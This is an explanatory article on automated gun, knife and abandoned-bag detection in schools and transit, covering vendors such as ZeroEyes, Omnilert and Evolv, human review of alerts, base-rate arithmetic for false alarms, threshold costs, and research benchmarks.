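# Automated detection of weapons and unattended objects in public places: false alarms and human review before police act

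## What do these systems detect, and who sees an alert before the police do?

Automated weapon and object detection uses software to pick out guns, knives or abandoned bags in public places, from security camera footage or the readings of a gate that people walk through. Schools, hospitals, stadiums and transit stations use it because guards cannot watch hundreds of screens at once and searching every visitor by hand is slow. When the software finds something that resembles its target, it sends an alert. A person, called the reviewer, is then supposed to confirm or cancel the alert before police set out. The alert chain is the sequence of people and systems that handle the alert, from the detector to the officer on the scene.

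These detectors score each object they find and raise an alert only when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more weapons but also triggers more false alarms from harmless objects such as umbrellas and phones. Vendors differ in where they set the threshold and in who has to check the extra alerts.

### Three kinds of detector

Visible-gun detection software searches video from a building's existing cameras for a firearm in view, usually in someone's hand. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* names three American companies, Omnilert, VOLT AI and ZeroEyes, as the main suppliers. VOLT AI told Education Week (2025) that its system also detects fights and medical emergencies.

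Camera-based gun detection works only when the weapon is visible to a camera. ZeroEyes tells customers that its software does not detect concealed or holstered weapons, and that as a rule of thumb the object must fill at least 0.1% of the pixels in the frame, in adequate light. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is a square about 45 pixels wide. Christopher Heilig, an executive at the company, argued in FOX 2 Detroit's *Metro Detroit schools implement AI gun detection system to better protect students* that past attackers have usually had the gun out as they entered the building. The January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville did not follow that pattern. According to Undark, the student went first to a restroom and then to the cafeteria, where he fired ten shots within 17 seconds. Omnilert's software was active in the school, but the gun never came into view of a camera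 that was running it.

Walk-through scanners are meant to detect weapons that cameras miss. People pass through at walking pace with phones and keys still in their pockets, and software sorts the sensor readings into probable weapons and ordinary belongings. The 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*) of Evolv Technology, the Massachusetts company that makes the Evolv Express scanner, lists the intended targets as firearms, improvised explosive devices and large tactical knives. Smaller knives are not on the list, and large ones can also get through. Undark recounts a 2022 case in Utica, New York, in which a student carried a hunting knife past Evolv scanners in his backpack and, police say, later attacked a classmate with it. Full bags are also difficult to screen. For schools and shared offices, Evolv sells a companion machine, eXpedite, which X-rays bags and needs no operator to read the images.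 Customers can also change the scanners' sensitivity settings, so two schools with the same model may get quite different results.

Video software for detecting abandoned objects broadly looks for something that has appeared in the scene, has stayed still for longer than a set period and has no owner nearby. The camera cannot show what is inside a bag, so a rucksack full of gym clothes looks the same as one containing a bomb. The software can establish at most that somebody left a bag.

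Most figures on how widely these products are used in 2026 come from the companies that sell them. Evolv told investors that it had 8,000 systems in place and more than 1,200 customers at the end of 2025, according to MarketBeat's summary of the call. In August 2026 it claimed to have customers in all 50 US states, Canada and Mexico, and to screen nearly 5 million people each day. Omnilert told Undark that more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its software. FOX 2 Detroit reports that ZeroEyes is used in school districts in 46 states, as well as in hospitals, offices and houses of worship, and Education Week reports that VOLT AI is used in 12 states. Transit agencies are newer customers. The Las Vegas area's transit authority has put ZeroEyes in all of its transit centers, and Vision Systems Design's *PA Transit Authority to Deploy AI Gun Detection System* describes plans to use the same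 software on SEPTA, Philadelphia's network. Undark found only limited independent data, and estimates only that "hundreds" of American school buildings have some form of AI weapons detection.

Two neighbouring school systems in Maryland are easy to confuse. Baltimore County has a $2.6 million contract with Omnilert for camera software, while Baltimore City has a $5.5 million contract with Evolv for walk-through scanners, Parker and Pryce reported for The Baltimore Sun.

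### From the detector to the officer

When a detector flags a possible gun on a school camera, it delivers an alert in less than a second, according to Omnilert. The alert contains a full still frame, an enlargement of the suspected gun, the camera's name and location, and a short video clip. The reviewer decides largely on that material, perhaps on a phone. If the reviewer confirms the alert, site staff may lock doors or warn people in the building, and somebody calls the police or the 911 center. A dispatcher turns the report into a call for service and sends officers. The officers know what the dispatcher told them, which may be a description that has already passed through several people.

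The stages do not always happen in order. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that the district's safety office validates or cancels each alert, but that other administrators and staff also receive the alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The Baltimore Banner, citing Maryland's inspector general for education, reported that fifteen people received the October 2025 alert at Kenwood High School, after which police drew guns on a student who had been holding a bag of chips. Ten of the fifteen worked for the county police department. In that district, some police employees can see an alert as early as the reviewers do, and a reviewer's cancellation goes to people who have already received the alert.

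### Who does the checking

ZeroEyes reviews every detection itself at an operations center that it staffs around the clock with former police officers and soldiers. A spokesperson told Undark that the analysts' screens stay blank until the software finds something. According to a ZeroEyes brochure (2026), the analyst checks whether the object is a real firearm, how the person is behaving and who else may be at risk, and looks at other camera angles if available. After confirming a gun, the center contacts 911 directly and alerts on-site security at the same time, then sends updates until the incident is over.

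The brochure gives the verification time as "as fast as 3-5 seconds". Elsewhere, ZeroEyes gives the same figure for sending the alert, which is a later step. Both times are best cases, so a buyer can infer little from them about the usual delay.

ZeroEyes says it tunes its software to catch guns first and limit false positives second, because its analysts will filter those out. So the company expects a good many false alerts that customers never see. On one version of its website, it promises that human verification "ensures zero false positives"; on another, it says only that verification "minimizes false positives". Only the second claim is believable, since the analysts decide in seconds. Both claims are about the alerts that leave the operations center, so a school cannot infer from them how often the software itself is wrong.

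Omnilert lets the customer choose who reviews alerts. In a comparison of the two products, Omnilert says that it tries to settle doubtful cases in the software before an alert goes out, while ZeroEyes leaves them to its reviewers. Omnilert is a competitor, but ZeroEyes' own account of its tuning fits this description fairly well. Baltimore County has its own staff do the review. Trained employees in the school safety department look at the image and notify the county police only if they validate it. The district puts the number of cameras at over 7,000; the inspector general counted 9,500.

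Omnilert argues, in writing aimed at large organisations, that a customer's own security center knows the building, the camera positions and the day's events better than an outside monitor can. Omnilert sells that option, but its point is fair, since someone on the staff may know that the drama club is rehearsing with prop rifles. It concedes that outside review suits organisations that lack a fully staffed center or need cover after hours, which probably includes many school districts.

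The company offers them its own monitoring service. Omnilert's *Professional Monitoring* advertises three American locations, industry certifications, and agents with backgrounds in law enforcement, health care and the military, half of whom average six to seven years' experience. It lists these credentials without a figure for how often the agents judge an image correctly. Customers can also use another monitoring company, such as ADT.

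An alert can go through two human reviews in a row. Omnilert's *Verification & Escalation* offers to deliver alerts to a customer's control room either "verified or unverified". With verified delivery, an outside agent has looked at the image before the customer's operator does; with unverified delivery, that operator is the first person to see it. Omnilert describes such combinations in general terms and names no school district that uses one. A second review can catch more false alarms, but it takes time and adds another chance to cancel a real alert. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly passes one false alarm in ten and wrongly cancels one real gun alert in twenty. If their mistakes were independent, only one false alarm in a hundred would pass both reviews, but the two reviewers would together cancel nearly one real gun alert in ten. Two people looking at the same blurred still will tend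 to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

With a walk-through scanner, the reviewer is a guard standing next to the person. A tablet shows the guard where on the body or in the bag the suspected weapon is, marked with what Evolv Technology calls a "Red Box", and the guard searches that spot. The search provides better evidence than a photograph, since the guard can find and hold the object. But a wrong alert also leads to an immediate search of the visitor, whether or not anyone calls the police.

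An alert about an unattended bag usually leaves more time for checks than one about a weapon. A control room operator can rewind the recording to see who left the bag, check whether that person is still nearby, and ask station staff to go and look. If the owner has only gone to buy a coffee, staff can resolve the alert without involving the police.

### How to count the mistakes

Four measures describe how well a detector performs, all calculated from the same four counts. In the invented example below, 1,000 people pass through a scanner in one day. Twenty of them are armed, far more than a school should expect.

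| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a weapon | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not carrying a weapon | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people scanned who carry weapons, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of real weapons that trigger an alert, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people who trigger one, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 18 of 67, or 27%. The same definitions apply to abandoned-object software, with bags in place of weapons.

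A false alarm is an alert raised when no weapon or abandoned object is there. A harmless detection correctly identifies an object that poses no danger, such as a forgotten suitcase or a gun that a plain-clothes officer is entitled to carry. Better image recognition can reduce false alarms but not harmless detections. An alert about a replica gun, such as a toy pistol, is a false alarm by this definition, but a vendor may well count it as a success. ZeroEyes claims over 1,000 verified dispatches "of actual weapons", while its spokesperson told Undark that the company had identified more than 1,000 guns, fake and real. If both figures count the same detections, the number of real guns is lower than the first claim implies.

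A percentage also means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. In the table, the same scanner on the same day is set off by 5% of harmless people, and 73% of its alerts are false. Sales material would presumably quote the 5% figure.

Error rates for camera software can also be counted per frame or per camera per day. If the software examines ten frames a second, one camera produces 864,000 frames a day. One false alarm per camera per day is then an error rate of about 0.0001% of frames, but a district with 7,000 such cameras would have 7,000 false alarms to review daily. According to a marketing paper from Intel, ZeroEyes analyses over three billion images a day; at that volume, an error rate of one in a million images would mean 3,000 wrong alerts every day. Detection rates also depend on the unit. A gun in view for 30 seconds appears in 300 frames, and software that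 flags only 30 of them has a detection rate of 10% per frame, though it has found the gun. Converting any of these rates into a rate per person requires a count of the people who walked past the camera.

Totals without a denominator are weaker evidence still. Evolv Technology says its customers have "tagged" over 1.7 million weapons since 2021. That figure may be accurate, but it doesn't show how many weapons went through untagged, which is needed for the detection rate, or how many people guards searched needlessly, which is needed for the false positive rate.

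The Baltimore Banner reports the inspector general's finding that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts in Baltimore County since 2023 required a call to law enforcement. This is a share of alerts, so it cannot be compared directly with a vendor's rate per frame. It also does not exactly measure precision, because an alert can correctly identify a gun and still give nobody a reason to call the police.

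## Why are most alerts false even when the detector is accurate?

Weapons are so rare that even a low error rate on harmless people produces more false alerts than there are weapons to find. In the scanner table above, 73% of alerts were false even though one person in fifty was armed. Far fewer people are probably armed at a real school entrance, so a larger share of the same scanner's alerts would be false there.

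### Precision from Bayes' rule

Precision depends on the base rate, π, the detection rate, d, and the false positive rate, f. If N people walk through, πN of them are armed and the scanner flags πdN. The other (1 − π)N are harmless and it flags (1 − π)fN. Precision is correct alerts divided by all alerts, so N cancels out:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Bayes' rule converts the chance that an armed person triggers an alert into the chance that a person who triggers an alert is armed. With the numbers from the table, the chance that a flagged person is armed is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. If only one person in 10,000 is armed, just 0.18% of the same scanner's alerts are correct, or about one in 560.

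Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, also writes the rule as odds. The odds that an alert is correct are d/f multiplied by π/(1 − π). The scanner is 18 times as likely to flag an armed person as a harmless one (0.90/0.05), so an alert multiplies the odds by 18. Starting odds of 1 to 49 become 18 to 49, but starting odds of 1 to 9,999 become only 18 to 9,999. Concluding that an alert must be right because f is tiny ignores the starting odds, a mistake statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy.

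The false positive rate usually matters much more than the detection rate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed this for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them left by attackers. If a detector caught every attack record and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alerts would be correct. Cutting its detection rate to 70% would lower that only to 58%. But if it wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, just 2% of its alerts would be correct even with perfect detection, and Axelsson expected that everyone would then ignore the alarm. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that the field still had no clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

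Laboratory precision figures for gun detectors also need correcting for how rarely guns appear in the field. *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (Qi, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reports 96% precision for its best gun classifier, on a test set of 998 images with guns and 980 without. Those figures imply that the classifier mistook about 4% of the gun-free images for guns. If only one in 1,000 images showed a gun, its precision would be about 2%. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) recommends test sets that are half guns as an inexpensive way to measure d and f, provided that the tester then calculates precision from the base rate expected in the field.

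### A network of 7,000 cameras

Suppose a school district runs gun detection on 7,000 cameras and the software examines one frame a second from each, or about 605 million frames a day. If it raises one false alert per ten million frames, each camera gives a false alert only about once every four months, but the network produces about 60 a day, or 22,000 a year.

If somebody holds a gun in view of a camera once a year, and the detector catches 80% of such guns, it will average 0.8 correct alerts and 22,000 false ones a year, so about one alert in 27,600 is correct. A detector that never missed a gun would improve this only to one in 22,000. For half of the alerts to be correct, the software would have to make fewer than one false alert per 270 billion frames.

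The detection rate here is per gun and the false positive rate is per frame, so the calculation compares expected numbers of alerts over a year. Cazares explains that rates per item suit such systems badly because a continuous stream has to be cut into arbitrary pieces before anyone can count the times the detector correctly raised no alarm. She recommends counting false alarms per hour, or per unit of area or distance. A district can also use a figure of 60 a day to work out how much checking its staff will have to do.

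All these inputs are invented, and the false alert rate is probably too high. Baltimore County, with a network of about this size, had thousands of alerts from 2023 to late 2025, while this example has 22,000 a year. But most alerts would still be false even if the inputs changed a lot. With a tenth of the false alerts and ten guns a year, there would be 8 correct alerts and 2,200 false ones, so about one alert in 280 would be correct.

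Whether precision worsens as the network grows depends on where the new cameras go. If the district doubles the cameras in its existing buildings, false alerts double while the number of guns shown may hardly change, so precision falls by almost half. If it merges with a similar district, guns and false alerts both double and precision stays the same, though staff have twice as many alerts to check. Pollanen likewise distinguishes between targets that stay fixed in number and targets that stay a fixed share of what is screened. He also argues that, beyond a certain scale, no adjustment of thresholds or algorithms can fix a screening system. That result applies to systems that match people against thousands of attributes, and it does not rule out a better gun detector.

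An alert with a one in 27,600 chance of being right is still useful, because the software has reduced 221 billion frames a year to 22,000 images, few enough for people to review.

### What reviewers add

Suppose a reviewer passes 95% of correct alerts and 1% of false ones. About 220 false alerts a year would still reach the police, along with 0.76 correct ones. Officers would go out about four times a week, and only about one call in 290 would involve a gun, even though the review raises that proportion nearly a hundredfold.

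In Cazares's cargo example, a second check works much better. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain explosives. The first machine catches 90 and wrongly flags 500 harmless items, a precision of 15%. A second machine, examining only those 590 items, raises precision to 78%, while the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 88%. By her counts, both machines wrongly flag 5% of the harmless items they receive. Precision rises mainly because the base rate is 15% for the second machine, compared with 1% for the first. The reviewer in the camera example has a base rate of one in 27,600, so even a much lower error rate leaves mostly false alerts.

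Those error rates may also be optimistic. The reviewer would see a real gun once every 15 months on average, with about 27,600 false alerts in between. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), people checking computer security alarms had 47% lower median precision when 86% of the alarms were false than when 50% were. Some of that drop would occur even if they judged each alarm equally well, because fewer of the alarms were real.

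If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, a second reviewer with the same error rates would reduce false alerts to about 2.2 a year and correct ones to 0.72, raising precision to about 25%. But reviewers who look at the same still image will probably share some mistakes.

Suppose instead that 2% of the false alerts, about 440 a year, show something that really looks like a gun, such as a toy pistol or a dark umbrella handle. Each reviewer passes half of these and cancels all the other false alerts, so each alone still passes 1% of false alerts. But of the 220 images that the first reviewer passes, the second now passes 110, compared with about 2 if their errors were independent.

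Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, included this overlap in their mathematical model of alarm systems by treating the machine and the person checking it as two noisy channels whose errors are partly correlated. In the camera example, the detector passes on only images that the software classifies as guns, and many of them will look like guns to a person too. The reviewer's error rate therefore has to be measured on alerts from the detector, because a test on randomly chosen frames would underestimate it.

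Repeated checks by the software can repeat the same mistake. The system built by Qi and colleagues follows a suspected gun from frame to frame and reports it only after classifying it as a gun more than three times. That removes momentary glitches, but an umbrella that looks like a rifle in one frame will probably look like one in the next. By Pollanen's rough formula, a year of daily observations whose errors persist for about 30 days counts as only about six independent observations. A second check therefore helps most when it uses different evidence, such as another camera angle or a staff member who can go and look.

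### Setting the threshold

A district could also change the alert threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer guns but raises more false alerts, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard rule. Let p be the probability that a particular threat is real, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_F, because it is a mistake only if there is no gun. Staying silent has an expected cost of pC_M. The alert is worth raising when pC_M is larger than (1 − p)C_F, which rearranges to:

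p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If missing a gun is 999 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the detector should raise an alert whenever the probability of a gun is above one in 1,000, even though an alert near that threshold is almost certainly false.

The p in this rule is a probability, but a detector's confidence score may not be one. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, in the guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn, notes that the rule applies directly only if the model is calibrated and the data are representative. If a model is calibrated, about 90% of the images it scores at 90% really show a gun. A detector calibrated on a data set in which half the images show guns is no longer calibrated in a school corridor, where guns are much rarer. Elkan shows how to correct the scores for a new base rate, assuming that images with guns and images without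 them each look the same as in the original data. If one corridor image in 1,000 shows a gun, a score of 90% from this detector corresponds to a real probability of about 0.9%.

### When is a missed gun worth thousands of false alarms?

ZeroEyes tunes its software to prioritize catching guns and relies on its analysts to reject the false positives. The usual argument for this kind of tuning is that a missed gun can lead to deaths, while a false alarm takes a few seconds of somebody's attention. The cost rule supports this argument when a reviewer cancels the false alarm. If the alarm reaches the police, C_F includes officers' time, perhaps a lockdown, and the risk of an armed confrontation with somebody who has done nothing wrong.

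The table below applies this to the 7,000 cameras, using invented costs of $1 for each review and $5,000 for each police response to a false alert. The last column gives the harm that each correct alert must prevent, on average, to cover these costs.

| Check before police respond | False alerts reaching police per year | Correct alerts reaching police per year | Harm each correct alert must prevent |
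|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22,000 | 0.80 | $138 million |
| One reviewer | 220 | 0.76 | $1.5 million |
| Two reviewers, fooled by the same kinds of image | 110 | 0.72 | $800,000 |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 2.2 | 0.72 | $46,000 |

The detector and the severity of a shooting are the same in every row, but the harm that a correct alert must prevent varies by a factor of about 3,000, depending only on what happens after the alert. A district that sends police on unreviewed alerts therefore cannot justify a low threshold by citing a vendor that reviews every alert.

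The last column is about harm prevented, which is less than the harm a gun might do. Someone with a visible gun may not intend to fire it. If a shooting does follow, the alert may come too late to stop it. At Antioch High School the student fired ten shots within 17 seconds, so even an instant alert would have left very little time to act. Elkan's general version of the rule allows for this by subtracting the harm that occurs when a gun triggers an alert from the harm that occurs when it is missed. He also warns that it is easy to measure harms from inconsistent baselines. Counting every death in a shooting as harm caused by a missed detection makes that mistake, unless an alert would have saved everyone.

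A system can also be worth having even if lowering its threshold is not, and the average for the whole system doesn't show the difference. Suppose the district lowers its threshold so that the detector catches 90% of guns instead of 80%, but raises 600 false alerts a day instead of 60. With one reviewer, the change would alert the police to about one more real gun every ten years and send them nearly 2,000 more false alerts every year. At the prices above, each additional gun caught would have to prevent about $107 million of harm to justify the cost, compared with $1.5 million per gun at the original threshold.

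This calculation still assumes that the reviewer works just as well with 600 alerts a day as with 60. If the reviewer becomes tired or cynical and starts forwarding fewer than about 84% of real guns to police, the more sensitive detector leads police to fewer guns than the old one did. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) gives the example of a smoke alarm so sensitive that people learn to ignore it, which leaves them in more danger than a less sensitive one would. Decades earlier, Sorkin and Woods used a model to show more generally that the best threshold for the detector alone is not the best one for the detector and the person together. Because this result comes from a model, it doesn't establish the right setting for a school.

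More alerts can sometimes help people do the job better. Gadala and colleagues had 47 people correct texts using a simulated spell-checker at two thresholds. The better setting depended on the person's ability and the difficulty of the text. On easier passages, abler participants made 30% fewer errors with the more sensitive setting. Participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting with which they did better, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a threshold. Spelling mistakes are far more common than guns, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about gun alerts.

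Some alarm systems also attach a level of likelihood to each alert, so that the person receiving it can respond differently to a weak suspicion and a strong one. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* (2020) cites earlier research in which people with three-level alarms were better at telling true alerts from false ones than people with a simple alarm set to a low threshold. The cost rule also supports different responses, because showing an image to a reviewer costs far less than sending armed officers. If a correct alert prevents $10 million of harm, then at the costs given above, a reviewer should see any image with more than a one in ten million chance of showing a gun, while police should go out only when the chance is above about one in 2,000.

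## How well do algorithms find guns and knives in surveillance footage?

Recent detectors find about nine in ten weapons in collections of fairly clear images. They do much worse on footage of real robberies, especially when it looks different from their training images. Researchers test them mostly on selected pictures, so the results rarely show how many false alarms a camera would raise in a day. The calculations above use a made-up figure for this.

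### How the software finds a visible weapon

Developers train a neural network on thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each weapon. The network then draws boxes on new video frames and gives each box a confidence score. The software drops boxes that score below a threshold, merges those that overlap on the same object and treats the remaining boxes as detections.

Detectors for live video also have to be fast. Olmos, Tabik and Herrera (2017), in *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning*, first slid a small window across the picture and classified each patch, which took 1.5 seconds for a 640 by 360 pixel image. They then switched to Faster R-CNN, a network that picks out regions likely to contain an object and classifies only those, which took 0.19 seconds for a larger image. The YOLO family of networks, common in newer systems, predicts all the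 boxes around objects in a single pass.

A detection in one frame is weak evidence, so many systems add checks before they raise an alert. The system built by Qi and colleagues runs its gun detector only when something in the scene moves, which prevents false detections in a static scene. A small classifier on the camera then makes the repeated checks described earlier. If the object passes, the camera sends a cropped image to a server, where a larger classifier checks it again. The larger classifier misclassifies about 4% of gun-free images, only slightly better than the small one's 5% or so.

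### Why a handgun can look like a phone

A handgun takes up very little of a surveillance image. *CCTV-Gun* (Yellapragada, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured handguns in three collections of such images. The average gun was 47 pixels across in frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, but 16 pixels across in low-resolution footage of real robberies and shootings. The hand covers the grip and trigger, often leaving only the barrel in view as a thin rectangle. A gun 16 pixels across shows no surface detail, so it can look like a phone in a hand, which is also a small, dark rectangle.

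Some detectors lose further detail by shrinking each frame before they analyse it. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) uses a network that takes images of 640 by 640 pixels. Shrinking a frame 1,920 pixels wide to that width reduces a 47-pixel gun to 16 pixels.

ZeroEyes' rule of thumb that a gun should fill at least 0.1% of the frame is therefore of little use without the camera's resolution. In a frame of 320 by 240 pixels, a gun measuring 16 by 16 pixels fills about 0.3% of the frame, three times the minimum, but the software has only about 250 pixels of it to analyze.

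Developers can reduce the confusion by training on objects that resemble weapons. Dumitru and Spînu included pictures of people holding phones, wallets, banknotes and cards, with no weapon marked, so that training penalised the network for detecting a weapon there. Qi and colleagues also added objects that their own cameras had wrongly flagged. Those examples are probably more useful, because the software has actually mistaken them for weapons.

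### Early tests and the cost of silence

In *Automated Detection of Firearms and Knives in a CCTV Image*, Grega, Matiolański and colleagues (2016) wanted as few false alarms as possible, even if that meant missing some weapons, because operators start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. Their gun detector combined a small neural network with a comparison of outlines. They tested it indoors, on films of one actor.

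The first version of Grega and colleagues' software detected the pistol in 95% of the frames that showed it. In a second film, of 7,920 frames, the actor had empty hands or held something harmless, such as a bag or a folded umbrella. The software correctly found no pistol in 99.3% of those frames, but it still produced about 50 false positives in roughly five and a half minutes. Grega and colleagues judged that unusable. They adjusted the rule for agreement between frames until the false positives in this film disappeared, which lowered the detection rate per frame from 95% to 36%.

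The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tuned the software on the same film they used to report the result. By a standard rule of thumb, if a test of length T produces no false alarms, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/T. The film lasted only five and a half minutes, so that limit is nearly 800 false alarms a day. Footage of a quiet corridor would presumably produce far fewer than footage of a man waving an umbrella, but the test can't show how many.

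Grega and colleagues tested knife detection on small image crops instead of continuous video. Their software recognised 81% of the crops with a knife and wrongly flagged 5% of those without. If that error rate held in use, software that checked 20 crops in every frame would average one false detection per frame. They suggest raising the threshold, since the software doesn't have to catch a knife in every frame. This works if the misses are scattered across frames, but a knife that is too small or dark to detect in one frame is probably too small or dark in the next.

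A year later, Olmos and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 3,000 pictures of pistols and tested it on 608 images, half of them with a pistol. The model found all 304 pistols but also flagged 57 of the 304 other images, or 19%. In their conclusion, they claim zero false positives, which contradicts their own table.

They also tested the software on seven low-quality YouTube clips, six of them from feature films, including *Pulp Fiction* and a James Bond film. Their counts add up to 889 pistols found out of 1,923 visible, or 46%, and 91 false detections. Film crews light and frame guns so that the audience notices them, which is not the case in footage from a camera on a corridor ceiling.

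The researchers required five correct detections in successive frames before the software raised an alarm. It did so in 27 of 30 scenes, after 0.2 seconds on average. But they had chosen scenes in which a person could clearly see a pistol, so the test did not measure false alarms.

### What happens on unfamiliar cameras

For "Real-time gun detection in CCTV: An open problem" (2020), González and colleagues staged a mock attack in front of three surveillance cameras and added computer-generated images from a game engine. In "Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance" (2020), Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues thought the poses in that footage were unnatural for a gun attack. Lim and colleagues produced another staged collection, the Monash Gun Dataset. Yellapragada and colleagues reused part of it, consisting of 2,857 images from 250 recordings with 41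 different backgrounds.

For CCTV-Gun, Yellapragada and colleagues combined images from both staged collections with 1,616 frames of real crimes from 74 videos in the UCF-Crime collection. They scored five networks by average precision, the usual measure in this field.

To calculate average precision, a tester ranks the boxes the software proposed from most to least confident. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a real gun closely enough, usually if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. At each step down the list, the tester calculates the share of boxes so far that are correct (precision) and the share of guns found so far (recall, which is the detection rate per gun). Average precision is the average of precision over all levels of recall, with a maximum of 100. For example, if a test set contains three guns and the four most confident boxes are right,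 right, wrong and right, precision is 100% at the first and second guns and 75% at the third, so average precision is about 92.

A high score means that the algorithm tends to rank real guns above harmless objects, but it does not measure how well the algorithm performs at the one threshold a school will use.

The table gives the best handgun score among the five networks that Yellapragada and colleagues tested.

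| Test images | Trained on the same collection | Trained only on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Monash, staged | 91.7 | 61.2 |
| González, staged | 48.9 | 27.3 |
| UCF-Crime, real crimes | 57.4 | 11.7 |

A network trained only on footage of staged attacks was close to useless at finding handguns in footage of real ones. It scored 11.7 for handguns but 64.4 for people, so it could still detect much of what was in the scene.

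Training on more gun images did not help either. Yellapragada and colleagues took five networks already trained on the two staged collections and trained them further on the real footage. Four scored lower than the same networks trained without the staged images, and the fifth scored the same.

These scores may understate how well the networks would perform in a new building. The real footage is only 320 by 240 pixels, far below a modern camera's resolution. In the González images, Yellapragada and colleagues treated knives and long guns as background, so a network lost points for putting a box around a shotgun. But those images are sharp, and the best network still scored only 27.3 without training on that collection. A vendor's score on its own images is therefore a poor guide to how the software will perform on a school's cameras.

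### Body pose and second opinions

The way a person stands may reveal a gun that is barely visible. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues used software to estimate the positions of joints such as the elbows and wrists, then cropped the image to the area around each hand. One version of their classifier received only these hand images, while another also received a stick-figure drawing of the body.

On 300 images from YouTube videos, the hand-only version found 219 of 297 handguns and made 6 false detections, judging by the percentages in the paper. Adding pose information raised these figures to 249 handguns and 22 false detections. The version that uses pose may be more likely than the hand-only version to mistake a phone or a drill for a handgun when someone points it with both arms outstretched.

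The gain also depended on footage similar to the training images. Average precision was 84 on test images from a set of YouTube clips that also supplied some of the training images. It fell to 35 on 300 Monash images from cameras not used in training. The pose version found only about 101 of the 300 handguns in those images, though that was still more than any other method in the test.

*MULTICAST* (Olmos, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues, 2021) describes a system meant to remove false alarms by checking each detection several times. Faster R-CNN first searches the whole frame with a very low confidence threshold of 0.1. A different detector then examines an enlarged area around each suspected gun. If it also detects a gun in five consecutive frames, the system raises its highest alarm. A third network predicts where the gun should appear next. If the first detector loses the gun, the second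 searches the predicted position for up to five frames.

MULTICAST and Faster R-CNN alone were tested on ten short clips from home security cameras, five with a handgun and five without. Faster R-CNN alone raised an alarm in every clip with a gun and in four of the five without. MULTICAST raised none in the gun-free clips but missed one of the guns. The paper reports this as an 80% reduction in false alarms, a difference of four clips. A system that raised false alarms in 45% of such clips would still have a one in twenty chance of raising none in five.

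MULTICAST adds extra stages to the Faster R-CNN detector. On video of a real jewellery robbery, it cut false detections from 130 to 33, but it found only 26 of 135 visible handguns, compared with 20 for Faster R-CNN alone. On a clip of someone firing a pistol outdoors, it also found more guns than Faster R-CNN alone, but false detections rose from 77 to 124.

In Dumitru and Spînu's tests on number plates, combining readings from several frames raised the number read correctly from 22 to 27 out of 33, but the software misread the other six in almost every frame. MULTICAST's second detector offers some protection against such persistent mistakes, since it rejected a drinking glass and a phone that the first detector kept flagging. But both detectors were trained on the same pistol pictures, so they may well share other blind spots.

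### Results from 2025 and 2026

Qi and colleagues complained in 2021 that researchers tested their algorithms on private datasets, which made it impossible to tell whose was better. This still makes it hard to name the best detector of 2026. In July 2026, Dumitru and Spînu reported that their network, a version of YOLO, reached 94.3% precision and 90.2% recall on 2,191 still images, with an average precision of 94.3.

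Dumitru and Spînu drew their test images from the same two public collections as their training images, and did not test the weapon detector on an unfamiliar collection. Their score is slightly higher than the 91.7 that Yellapragada and colleagues reported for Monash in 2023, and far higher than the 11.7 they reported for real crimes, but only scores from similar tests make a fair comparison. Dumitru and Spînu also put guns, knives and blunt objects such as baseball bats into a single "weapon" class, so the result doesn't show how well the network finds knives.

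In the paper, requiring confirmation across frames reduced false alarms for fire and smoke from 13 of 25 harmless clips (52%) to one (4%). The weapon detector uses similar confirmation, but the researchers did not measure its false alarms on video.

*Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) reverses the usual order. One model first classifies whether a video contains a gun, using appearance and changes over time. A detector then locates the gun only in videos classified as containing one.

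Other researchers want to add a vision-language model, which can describe a picture in words and answer questions about it. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) proposes storing a series of frames and passing them to such a model in two stages, so that it can assess the context and write a structured report. In principle, the model might recognise that an object flagged as a gun is a phone because the person holding it is talking into it.

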